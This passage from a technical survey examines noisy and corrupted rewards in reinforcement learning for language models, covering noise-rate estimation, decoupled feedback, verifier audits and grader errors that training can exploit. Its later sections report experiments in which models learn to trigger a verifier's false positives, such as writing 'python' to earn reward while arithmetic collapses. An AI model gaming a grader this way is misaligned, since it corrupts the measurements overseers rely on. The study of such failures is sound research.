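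Another option is to use the labels of similar cases. If a case and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, their three noisy labels can serve as three readings of it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 99 percent of cases met this condition when the program measuring similarity had learned from clean labels, and around 80 percent when it had learned from noisy ones. This approach is less suited to mathematical answers, because two nearly identical solutions can differ in a digit that determines whether the answer is correct.

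### Readings that are wrong together

Three copies of the same checker always agree. If they accept half of the answers, the covariance is 0.25 and the third moment is 0, so the formulas give c = 0.5 and J = 1 or −1. Designers who exclude the mirror image, J = −1, would conclude that the checker never makes mistakes, whatever its real noise rates.

Different language models share some mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. Together, the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different companies, so choosing better judges may not make their errors independent.

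*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* includes a simulation in which three judges' errors have a common cause. The formulas for independent judges gave a success rate of 50.2 percent, but the true rate was 52.5 percent. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3 to 59.7 percent, which includes the true rate but is much less precise.

We can't tell from the three judges' verdicts how much dependence to allow for. That requires other information, such as human grades for some of the same answers. In the same paper, as dependence increased, the average error of estimates based only on the judges rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Estimates that also used human verdicts on a random tenth of the answers stayed within 1 point of the truth on average.

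### Anchor points

An anchor point is a case whose true label is certain. If designers know that the robot is in the hallway, every reward it receives there is a false positive. If it receives 200 rewards in 1,000 such steps, ρ0 is about 20 percent. Designers could estimate ρ1 in the same way from 1,000 steps in which they know the robot is scrubbing. Using both kinds of anchor also rules out the mirror image, because designers know which room is good.

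One kind of anchor is not enough. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of the answers that its designers know to be correct, and half of the model's answers overall. Then ρ1 is 20 percent, but the success rate could be anything from 0 to 62.5 percent, depending on ρ0.

Researchers who study label noise often assume that anchor points exist, without knowing in advance which cases they are. *Dual T* (2020) describes how they look for these points and use the observed label probabilities there to fill in the noise matrix. For a verifier with J above 0, the acceptance rate on any question lies between ρ0 and 1 − ρ1. If acceptance rates range from 20 to 90 percent across questions, ρ0 is at most 20 percent and ρ1 at most 10 percent. The rates equal these limits only if the model always fails the question with the lowest acceptance rate and always solves the one with the highest.

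If the model solves its best question 95 percent of the time and ρ0 is 20 percent, an acceptance rate of 90 percent implies a ρ1 of 6.3 percent. Treating that question as an anchor would raise the estimate to 10 percent.

Designers can also make their own anchors by giving the verifier answers they know to be right or wrong. These answers need to resemble the model's. A checker that compares text always accepts its own reference answers, so testing it with them would suggest that ρ1 is 0, even though it would still reject a correct answer written as 12/36.

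The problem is harder if every answer has its own pair of noise rates, because an anchor then gives no information about other answers without a further assumption. Pan and colleagues note that such rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, so they add a small set of clean judgments. Their method adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected feedback matches the clean judgments on similar answers. They prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones if this matching succeeds, true preferences are locally identifiable, and the estimated rates for each answer add up to less than 1. The last condition excludes the mirror image.

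### Decisions that don't require the exact rates

Designers may not need to know the noise rates exactly. In the earlier comparison, methods A and B received rewards for 62 and 55 percent of their answers. Designers can conclude that A is better if they know only that J is above 0.

They need more information if A is also more expensive and worth using only if it solves at least 10 percent more of the questions. A's true advantage is 7 points divided by J. If J is between 0.5 and 1, the advantage is between 7 and 14 points, so they can't tell from the rewards alone whether A is worth using.

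Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this kind of problem for agents that learn a reward function from demonstrations or comparisons. The reward functions that fit the feedback make up what they call the feasible set. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over this set, whereas most existing methods pick one member and treat it as the true reward.

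The equivalent choice for methods A and B is to estimate the advantage at 10.5 points, halfway between the limits. This estimate is wrong by at most 3.5 points. If that is too imprecise for the decision, designers have to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

Limits on J alone would not be enough at the charging station, where the observed reward for loitering depends on ρ0.

### When only a few states are corrupt

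The no-free-lunch theorem allows every state to be corrupt. In practice, designers may have good reason to think that a sensor fails in only a few places. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider environments in which some states are certain to be safe and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

The agent can also reach every state and stay there as long as it likes, and high true rewards are common among the risky states. These conditions make the task easier, so if the agent still does badly, the cause isn't a trap or the only good state being impossible to find.

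Suppose a building has six risky rooms and at most two of them are corrupt. The robot visits them all and observes these rewards:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

An ordinary agent goes to room 6 and stays there. If the second row is correct, it earns 1/6 per step when it could have earned 1 in room 1, so its regret per step approaches 5/6. With n risky rooms, the same construction gives a regret per step of 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 for a hundred rooms.

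Everitt and colleagues also consider a more cautious agent, which treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects. It can do just as badly. For example, it might discount the perfect score in room 6 and choose room 5, but the observations are equally consistent with a building in which the true reward is 1/6 in room 5 and 1 in room 1. Once the agent has visited every room, further visits give the same observations, so it keeps choosing the same room. Whichever room it chooses, that room is among the worst in some possible building.

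Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result concerns the worst case. If two of a hundred rooms are corrupt at random, any particular room has only a 2 percent chance of being corrupt. But if faults tend to raise the observed reward, an agent that seeks high observed rewards is much more likely than that to choose a corrupt room.

### Learning about one state from another

The agent can't check its preferred room by staying there, just as the robot couldn't check the shower while standing in it. The remedy in both cases is to use reports about that room received in other rooms, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback.

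They illustrate the difference with two states and rewards of 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can distort everything the agent learns there, including reports about the other state. If the two states are the hallway and the kitchen, the possibilities are:

| Feedback | Learned in the hallway | Learned in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (hallway, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
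| Ordinary | Hallway 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Hallway 0, kitchen 1 | Hallway 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |

At most one room is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, either the hallway reading or the kitchen reading could be wrong, but not both, which rules out only (1, 0). With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both rooms to have given a false report, leaving (0, 1) as the only possible answer.

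Two rooms are enough here because their reports agree. If they disagreed about the kitchen, the robot couldn't tell which was right. In general, 2q rooms can split evenly, so the majority vote in the shower example needs more than 2q rooms.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can reach all the states and each state has either one safe observer or more than 2q observers. If the agent also maximises expected true reward, its regret per step approaches zero. An agent that maximises observed reward would still go to the shower after learning that the reward there is false, because its objective stays the same.

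The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has observed every state from every state that provides a report about it. The expected time is finite but can be enormous. The bound is

4 × D × A^(2D) × S³,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. For two rooms, two actions and a travel time of 1, this is 128 steps. For ten rooms, four actions and a travel time of 5, it is about 21 billion. An agent that planned its route could be much faster, so the bound shows only that the true rewards are learnable.

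Decoupled feedback can come from stories as well as human evaluations, since a story can also describe a situation the agent isn't in. An agent can also watch a supervisor choose between two actions and infer which resulting state is better. These choices tell the agent only about states it can reach from where it is, so some states may have too few observers. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider careful human evaluations and stories safer.

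Decoupled feedback still requires an assumption about errors. If every room gives the same false reports, the robot can't distinguish this from a building in which every report is true. The limit q rules out that case, but designers must set it from what they know about the sensors. If they set q to 1 but two of the three rooms that report on the shower are faulty and both report a reward of 1, the robot will conclude that the shower is good.

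## Why measured noise rates are unreliable

Rewards alone don't determine the noise rates, so every method of estimating them relies on an assumption or on outside information. Designers can treat the most common of many readings, a second verifier's verdicts, or a small set of labels assumed to be clean as correct. Each method gives a definite number even when the source it relies on is wrong.

### Voting over repeated readings

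Wang and colleagues start with a confusion matrix that contains no errors and update it as rewards arrive:

1. The agent records the rewards it observes for each pair of state and action.
2. Once it has enough records, it treats the most common reward for each pair as the true one.
3. It counts the rewards that disagree. If the pairs with a voted reward of 1 have 1,000 readings between them, and 100 of those are 0, the estimated ρ1 is 10 percent.
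4. It corrects its rewards with the new matrix and repeats the count as more rewards arrive.

Voting underestimates the noise when there are few readings per pair, because wrong readings sometimes win the vote and then count as correct. The table shows the average estimate when 30 percent of readings are wrong and there are two reward levels.

| Readings per pair | Votes that are wrong | Estimated error rate |
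|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 21% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% |
| 25 | 2% | 30% |

In a large task, an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, so Wang and colleagues group similar states. They use 80 groups in CartPole, which has two actions, so 10,000 steps give an average of about 60 readings for each combination of group and action. In the Atari games, they treat 32 adjacent frames as one state and keep only the latest 1,000 of these states. They report that the estimates were highly robust to how finely they divided the states.

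Grouping works only if the true reward is the same throughout a group. Suppose the agent scores one real point during 32 adjacent frames, and 10 percent of rewards are flipped. On average, the agent observes four 1s, so the majority vote is 0 and the real point counts as an error. The estimated ρ0 is then 12.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Groups in which most frames score a point are rare, so the agent has little data for estimating ρ1.

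Repeated readings can't detect an error that is the same every time. In the sunlit alcove, the camera reports scrubbing on every step, so the readings all agree and the estimated error rate is 0.

### When most readings are wrong

With two reward levels, voting can never estimate an error rate above 50 percent, because the voted reward always matches at least half of the readings for a state-action pair. If 70 percent of readings are wrong, the wrong reward wins the vote and the estimate is 30 percent. Yet Wang and colleagues report success with estimated rates at noise levels of 0.7 and 0.9.

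Their appendix defines the noise level as a weight, ω:

C = (1 − ω) × identity matrix + ω × noise matrix.

For symmetric noise with two reward levels, the noise matrix swaps the levels, so the weight ω is the flip rate. At ω = 0.7, 70 percent of rewards are wrong.

The same noise weight can do less harm when there are many reward levels. In the pendulum task, one kind of noise spreads errors at random over all 17 levels. At a weight of 0.7, the correct level appears about 34 percent of the time and each wrong level about 4 percent, so the correct level still wins the vote.

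CartPole has only two levels, so this doesn't explain the results there. The true reward is +1 at every step, so if 70 percent of rewards become −1, nearly every pair with many readings should get a voted reward of −1. The matrix then has almost no data for a true reward of +1. If that row keeps its starting values, the corrected reward averages −1 per step and the agent should learn to drop the pole. But one of the algorithms, DQN, came close to the maximum score with estimated rates.

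The procedure in the paper doesn't explain this score. A program that knew +1 was the only true reward in CartPole could succeed at any flip rate below 100 percent, but Wang and colleagues say they assumed no additional knowledge about the noise or the true rewards. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, their results at 0.7 and 0.9 are weak evidence that voting works when most readings are wrong.

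CartPole also shows that a positive J is not enough for voting to work. At this noise level, ρ1 is 0.7 and ρ0 is 0, so J is 0.3 and designers who knew the rates could correct the rewards. Voting fails because ρ1 is above 0.5.

### A second verifier for rejected answers

Cai and colleagues estimate ρ1 during training by sending some of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Each rejected answer has a 10 percent chance of this second check, which they call an appeal. Each reversal therefore stands for about ten false negatives:

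estimated ρ1 = 10 × reversals / (10 × reversals + accepted answers).

Suppose the model writes 1,024 answers in one training step. The checker accepts 400 of them, and a second verifier rechecks 62 of the 624 rejections. If it reverses four, that scales up to about 40 wrong rejections among the 624, so the estimated ρ1 is 40/440, or 9 percent. Three reversals would have given 7 percent, and five 11 percent. To smooth out this variation, Cai and colleagues keep a running average in which each new estimate has a weight of 10 percent.

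The estimate assumes that nearly all accepted answers are correct and that the second verifier makes no mistakes. Even a fairly accurate second verifier can distort it, because most rejected answers are wrong. In the example, 40 of the 624 rejected answers are correct and 584 are wrong. If the second verifier accepts all 40 correct answers but also 10 percent of the wrong ones, the estimated ρ1 rises from 9 to about 20 percent.

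Figures from one of their runs, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, suggest that this may have happened. In that run, 9.3 percent of all answers went to appeal and 27 percent of the appeals succeeded. If each rejected answer had the default 10 percent chance of an appeal, the checker must have rejected about 93 percent of all answers. The estimated false negatives would then make up about 26 percent of all answers, compared with the 7 percent that the checker accepted. This implies an average ρ1 of nearly 80 percent, while Huang and colleagues found 7 to 14 percent for rule-based checkers in mathematics.

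The model may have written many correct answers in formats the checker couldn't read, or the second verifier may have accepted many wrong answers. Another result from Cai and colleagues supports the second explanation. When they rewarded answers that the checker had rejected but the second verifier accepted, without any further correction, three of the four models did worse on average than with the checker alone. Rewarding those answers should have helped if most of them were correct.

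All four models improved when Cai and colleagues used the appeals to set the forward correction. But this doesn't show that the estimated ρ1 was accurate, because the forward correction depends so little on it.

### A small set of clean labels

Pan and colleagues use a few clean judgments to estimate separate noise rates for each answer. A network predicts the rates, and the correction formula uses them to turn the answer's noisy feedback into an estimate of the true preference. The method then pairs the noisy answers with the clean ones in the way that gives the smallest total mismatch. A pair's mismatch is larger if the two answers differ in meaning, or if the corrected feedback differs from the clean judgment. Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce the total mismatch.

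The method has to consider meaning because matching the share of positive judgments isn't enough. If 60 percent of the clean judgments are positive, a network could correct the noisy feedback so that 60 percent of it is positive and still mark the wrong answers as positive. Penalizing differences in meaning makes the method compare feedback on medical answers mainly with clean judgments on other medical answers.

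This requires the clean answers to cover roughly the same mix of subjects as the noisy ones, because the method must pair everything in both sets. Suppose experts concentrate on medicine because mistakes there are dangerous, so medicine makes up half of the clean set but only 10 percent of the noisy set. Then at least 40 percent of the pairing joins clean medical judgments to noisy answers about other subjects.

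A small clean set also limits precision. Suppose it contains 120 good answers, and users rejected 12 of them. The estimated ρ1 is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 17 percent. If designers want separate rates for ten subjects, each estimate rests on only 12 good answers. One rejection among 12 gives an interval of about 1 to 35 percent. Pan and colleagues' network can pool information from similar answers, but then its estimates depend on which answers it treats as similar.

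### Errors that answers and judges share

A verifier's errors on different answers to the same question aren't independent. If it can't parse a particular notation, for example, it may reject several answers for that reason. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which verifier failures within groups of eight answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean that the verifier fails on either all or none of the answers in each group. They caution that shared question difficulty may explain part of the correlation.

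A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would provide as much information about the average error rate:

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7.

An audit of 1,000 answers to 125 questions therefore measures the error rate about as precisely as 212 independent answers would. If it finds an error rate of 10 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 6 to 14 percent, compared with 8 to 12 percent for 1,000 independent answers. Designers can avoid most of this loss of precision by checking one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

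Adding judges has the same problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier models acting as judges provide only as much information as about two independent judges. By the same formula, the judges' errors would have a correlation of about 0.44.

Suppose each of the nine judges misjudges 20 percent of answers. Suppose also that something in 44 percent of the answers leads all nine to the same verdict, and that they judge the rest independently. The majority is then wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent if the judges were always independent.

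Designers who treat the majority verdict as the true reward would also measure each judge's error rate as about 11 percent instead of 20 percent. Shared errors make the judges look more accurate than they are, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the majority is counted as correct.

### Rates that change during training

A verifier's average error rates can change when the model's answers change, even if the verifier stays the same. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues added artificial errors so that the verifier rejected 5 percent of correct answers in low-risk formats and 45 percent in high-risk ones. If half of a model's correct answers were in high-risk formats, the overall share of correct answers rejected, ρ1, would be 25 percent. If the model then learned to avoid those formats, ρ1 would fall to 5 percent, and designers who still used the first measurement would overestimate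 it fivefold.

False positives can become more common as models improve. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier in the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, which works without a reference answer, rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models it judged became stronger. The share fell from 68 to 17 percent, so ρ0 rose from 32 to 83 percent. One plausible reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work.

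Designers who rely on an outdated rate can miss a change of this size. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, ρ1 is 10 percent, and ρ0 has risen from 32 to 83 percent. The verifier accepts 86.5 percent of the answers, and designers who still use the old ρ0 would calculate a success rate of 94 percent.

Zhou and colleagues compare different models, so their figures don't show how much noise rates change while one model trains. Gupta and Joshi suggest that audits of fixed answers may understate how often a model in training produces false positives it can exploit. They note that nobody has measured this directly, but they cite a reward model for reasoning steps that became less accurate as reinforcement learning went on.

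Updating the estimate during training helps only if the method measures the rate that is changing. Cai and colleagues' appeals cover only rejected answers. Suppose the model in the example with 1,024 answers learns to write 300 wrong answers that the checker accepts. The number of accepted answers rises from 400 to 700, but there are still 40 false negatives, so the estimated ρ1 falls from 9 to 5 percent. The checker appears to be improving even though it is accepting more wrong answers.

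The running average also reacts slowly. Ten updates after a sudden change, 35 percent of its weight still comes from before the change.

### What an audit can miss

Suppose designers check a grader's verdicts on 300 random answers by hand and find no errors. If the error rate were 1 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time, so at 95 percent confidence the rate could still be as high as 1 percent. In general, if an audit finds no errors, the rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of answers checked, at the same confidence level.

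This limit applies to all kinds of error combined. If 270 of the 300 answers are correct, only the other 30 can reveal a false positive, so ρ0 could be as high as 9.5 percent. This makes ρ0 hard to measure by random sampling when the model has a high success rate. Designers would learn more about ρ0 from a sample with many wrong answers.

A small audit will probably miss a rare error. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the grader accept anything. An audit of 300 answers would miss the phrase 97 percent of the time, and designers would have to check about 30,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

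Training produces far more answers than an audit covers. With 1,024 answers per step, as in Cai and colleagues' setup, the phrase would appear about 100 times in 1,000 steps, even if the model never learned to use it more often. So even after a clean audit, the model could still find such a phrase during training.

### Wrong labels that turned out to be right

Researchers sometimes add errors on purpose to set the noise rate exactly, but even then the stated rate can be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined a dataset in which every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. The dataset came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that training on it gave accuracy within 5 percent of training on clean data. Its reference answers were generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had been rejected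 by a checker.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct, because of incomplete answer keys and unrecognised equivalent forms.

To remove the correct labels, they asked GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem. They then used a program and another language model to compare the labels with these lists, checked samples by hand and revised the instructions when they found mistakes. This removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no mistakes in the final sample of 100, but with a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

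If only 16.4 percent of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1 percent of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the cleaning missed many correct labels, and the final check makes the latter unlikely.

After cleaning the data, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward:

- Training on the wrong labels gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on clean labels.
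- A format reward, which accepted any response that put an answer in a box, did about as well as the wrong labels or better.
- Random whole numbers as labels left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training.

The loss in single-attempt score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. "Destructive" therefore fits the random labels better than it fits a small share of wrong ones. But when the model had several attempts at each problem, training on wrong labels left it up to 6.1 points worse than the untrained model.

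The average observed reward was 149 percent higher with the wrong labels than with clean ones. The wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the model could match them easily. Designers who looked only at the rewards would have preferred the wrong labels.

Knowing the exact noise rate didn't make up for the wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested five modified training algorithms on data with 50 percent wrong labels, including the forward correction with the true rates. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. The checker rejected every correct answer on half of the questions and normally accepted them on the other half, so a single ρ1 of 50 percent was wrong for both halves.

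The researchers found similar damage from natural human errors. They took 600 database questions, corrected the 372 that had annotation errors, and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both versions. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. This is more direct evidence about ordinary annotation errors than the experiment with artificial labels, although it covers only one kind of task.

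### Why some models improve with random rewards

Some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are random or wrong, and researchers disagree about why. A higher test score after training therefore doesn't prove that a grader is accurate.

Shao and colleagues reported gains of up to 24 percent on MATH-500 with their supposedly wrong labels. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao's group suggested that the gains came from reasoning patterns the model had learned before reinforcement learning. On this account, training makes the model use these patterns more often, even if the rewards don't indicate which answers are correct.

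Zhu and Kang instead attribute the result to correct labels in the data. This explains part of the result, since the gap on MATH-500 between training on wrong labels and training on clean labels was 9 points after they removed the correct labels. But it can't explain gains from coin-flip rewards, which don't use labels.

The experiment with random whole numbers as labels doesn't settle that question either. A coin flip rewards half of all answers, whereas a random number between 1 and 1,000 rarely matches an answer, so almost every reward is 0. The few rewards go only to whole-number answers, never to an answer such as 1/3. The collapse with random labels is therefore compatible with improvement from coin flips.

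Better formatting could also explain the higher scores. If a model often solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place, learning the expected format can raise its score without improving its mathematics. The format reward also raised scores, which supports this explanation for the gains from wrong labels. Coin-flip rewards don't favor well-formatted answers, so something else would have to improve the format.

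The clipping rule in GRPO may affect how a model learns from noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang cite experiments by Shao and colleagues and by Park and colleagues as evidence of this effect. When rewards are coin flips, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the updates would cancel out on average without clipping. The rule typically blocks further increases once a token's probability has risen by 20 percent, and further decreases once it has fallen by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because its probability can't exceed 1. The rule can therefore limit only decreases for this token, while it can limit both increases and decreases for a token with a probability of 0.1.

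This can make the model's most common choices even more common. If its usual approach to a problem is good, its score rises, while a model with a worse usual approach may gain nothing or decline. This would help explain why the effect differs between models.

A model might also have memorized test problems during earlier training and reproduce the answers more often after reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang guarded against this by including two competitions whose problems appeared after the model's last update.

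These explanations can all be partly right, and in each of them the score can rise without an accurate grader. Designers can check whether a grader's rewards contributed to an improvement by training the same model once with coin-flip rewards and once with a format reward, then comparing the results. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with Python programs, the model barely improved when J was 0, so most of the improvement with correct rewards depended on the information in them.

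Even a clear gain over these comparison runs isn't enough to determine the noise rates. In Rad and colleagues' two runs with J = 0.3, the grader misjudged 70 percent of correct answers in one and 70 percent of wrong answers in the other, yet the model did better in both than in the run with J = 0.

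## Exploitable errors and misspecified rewards

Rad and colleagues added their errors at random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. Many real graders instead make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature. If the mistake is a false positive and the model can produce the feature, the error is exploitable, and training can lead the model to trigger it routinely, even if it was rare at first.

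### How a rare error becomes a habit

Suppose a judging model accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase and otherwise makes no mistakes. The language model in training solves 20 percent of the questions and uses the phrase in one answer in 1,000, whether or not the answer is right. Training then reinforces the phrase in four steps:

1. The model writes the phrase by chance. With 1,024 answers per training step, this happens about once a step.
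2. The judge accepts that answer, which is probably wrong. If the other seven answers in its group earn nothing, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.
3. The update makes every token of the accepted answer more likely, including the phrase.
4. The model uses the phrase more often, the judge makes more false positives, and each one reinforces the phrase again.

The table shows what happens if each round of training raises the odds of the phrase by half and the model learns nothing else.

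| Rounds | Answers with the phrase | ρ0 | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 77% | 77% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The judge stays the same throughout, but its Youden's J falls from 0.999 to 0.005 because the answers have changed. By the end, nearly every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the model stops learning about the questions too.

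A random false positive also reinforces the answer that receives it. But similar answers are no more likely to be falsely rewarded than other wrong answers, so the model cannot learn to exploit the errors. Systematic false negatives, unlike systematic false positives, become rarer during training, because the model learns to avoid the feature that triggers them.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues chose sums of decimal numbers for their experiments because a program can check every answer exactly. A typical question was 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO for up to 500 steps. Each step used 256 answers, four per question. The table shows the share of correct answers to 500 new questions after training with different verifiers.

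| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
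| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Each row comes from a separate training run. The "python" run started with the untrained Qwen model at about 20.6 percent, not 85.6, and ended at 0.6 percent.

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors as a delay. That fits the Qwen results, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo ended 13.5 points below clean training. This shortfall is a delay only if longer training would have closed it.

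In one experiment, even an extreme systematic false negative only delayed learning. The verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so ρ1 was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then began to improve at arithmetic.

The verifier that accepted near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, because the model could already get close to the right number. Exact answers then earned little more reward than wrong ones, so training did little to make the model exact.

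The two keywords led to different results because the models learned the style of answer that goes with each word. After "Certainly", the model wrote out ordinary working, most of which was correct. After "python", it wrote a program that was never run and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

A correct answer without the keyword "python" still earned the full reward. But at the start of training, only about one in five answers without the keyword was correct, while every answer with it earned a reward. Once nearly all answers contained the keyword, nothing pushed the model back towards correct arithmetic. With 16 attempts at each question, the untrained Qwen model solved 86.2 percent of the questions at least once, while the model trained with "python" solved 4.0 percent.

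These patterns also appeared with two other training algorithms, in repeated runs, and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. A smaller Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions was an exception: it never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did not harm it.

The keyword also did less damage when it worked only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen got worse at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the error, probably because a wrong answer with the keyword then received an average reward of only 0.5, while a correct answer always received 1.

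### Why the starting error rate did not predict the result

Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common a trigger was before training and whether it tended to appear in good answers. They measured the second with the conditional advantage. For a trigger t, this is

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t,

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from its true reward.

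In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If it appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.33.

To compare many triggers, they collected 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model and looked for sequences of three tokens that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 of these sequences, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Four examples show the pattern:

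| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The untrained model got about four in five answers wrong, so a trigger's frequency is a rough guide to the starting ρ0. The last two triggers had similar frequencies, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. With "to the result", the model described each addition in words and usually got it right. With "reason step by", it kept repeating the instructions and never answered.

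Rare triggers with a positive conditional advantage also caused plateaus. Training on correct answers made these triggers more common, and the false rewards then had more effect. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear, and the model trained with "let me verify" as the trigger ended up almost as good as one trained on clean rewards.

Egashira and colleagues say such triggers fade because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the verifier rewarded "let me verify" every time it appeared. The model may have learned to do the sums before the phrase became common enough to matter.

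Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in performance follows the product of frequency and conditional advantage, but the four examples don't fit this rule well. With frequencies in percent, the product is −0.8 for "let me verify" and 1.1 for "add the first", yet "let me verify" did better. It seems safer to treat frequency and conditional advantage as two separate warning signs.

Another experiment shows even more directly that a lower error rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted near misses, so that it accepted them only above the right number or only below it. Each new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. Errors on one side probably taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

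### When accepted errors displace correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training favours wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. They assume that the verifier doesn't change and never rejects a correct answer, and they treat training as a smooth process without random variation.

Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then a(1 − h). If a rises from 60 to 80 percent while h rises from 20 to 50 percent, the observed reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 48 to 40 percent. In general, correctness falls whenever

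a × (rate of change of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of change of a).

Whether h grows depends on how the model's parameters link the different kinds of answer. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction of change in the parameters that makes its group more likely fastest. The share h grows if

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + h × |s_E − s_C|² > 0.

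The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with h, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

In the simplest case, the model chooses between one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts and one answer that it rejects, with a separate adjustable score for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2h, so h grows if it is above one half. The verifier rewards both accepted answers equally, and the more common one displaces the other. Rad and colleagues found the same competition between correct methods.

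In a language model, the answers share parameters, so the threshold can be higher or lower and can change during training. Moya and colleagues simulated this sharing in small tasks where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of answers. When 10 percent of those accepted answers were wrong, correctness rose throughout training. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the start. The researchers changed only the starting error rate, so it did matter here. Egashira and colleagues' triggers, by contrast, also differed in the style of answer they encouraged.

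### What audits corrected

The noise rates can't be determined from the rewards alone, and Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record doesn't help. The same verdicts from the verifier lead to the same model updates and the same answers, whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong.

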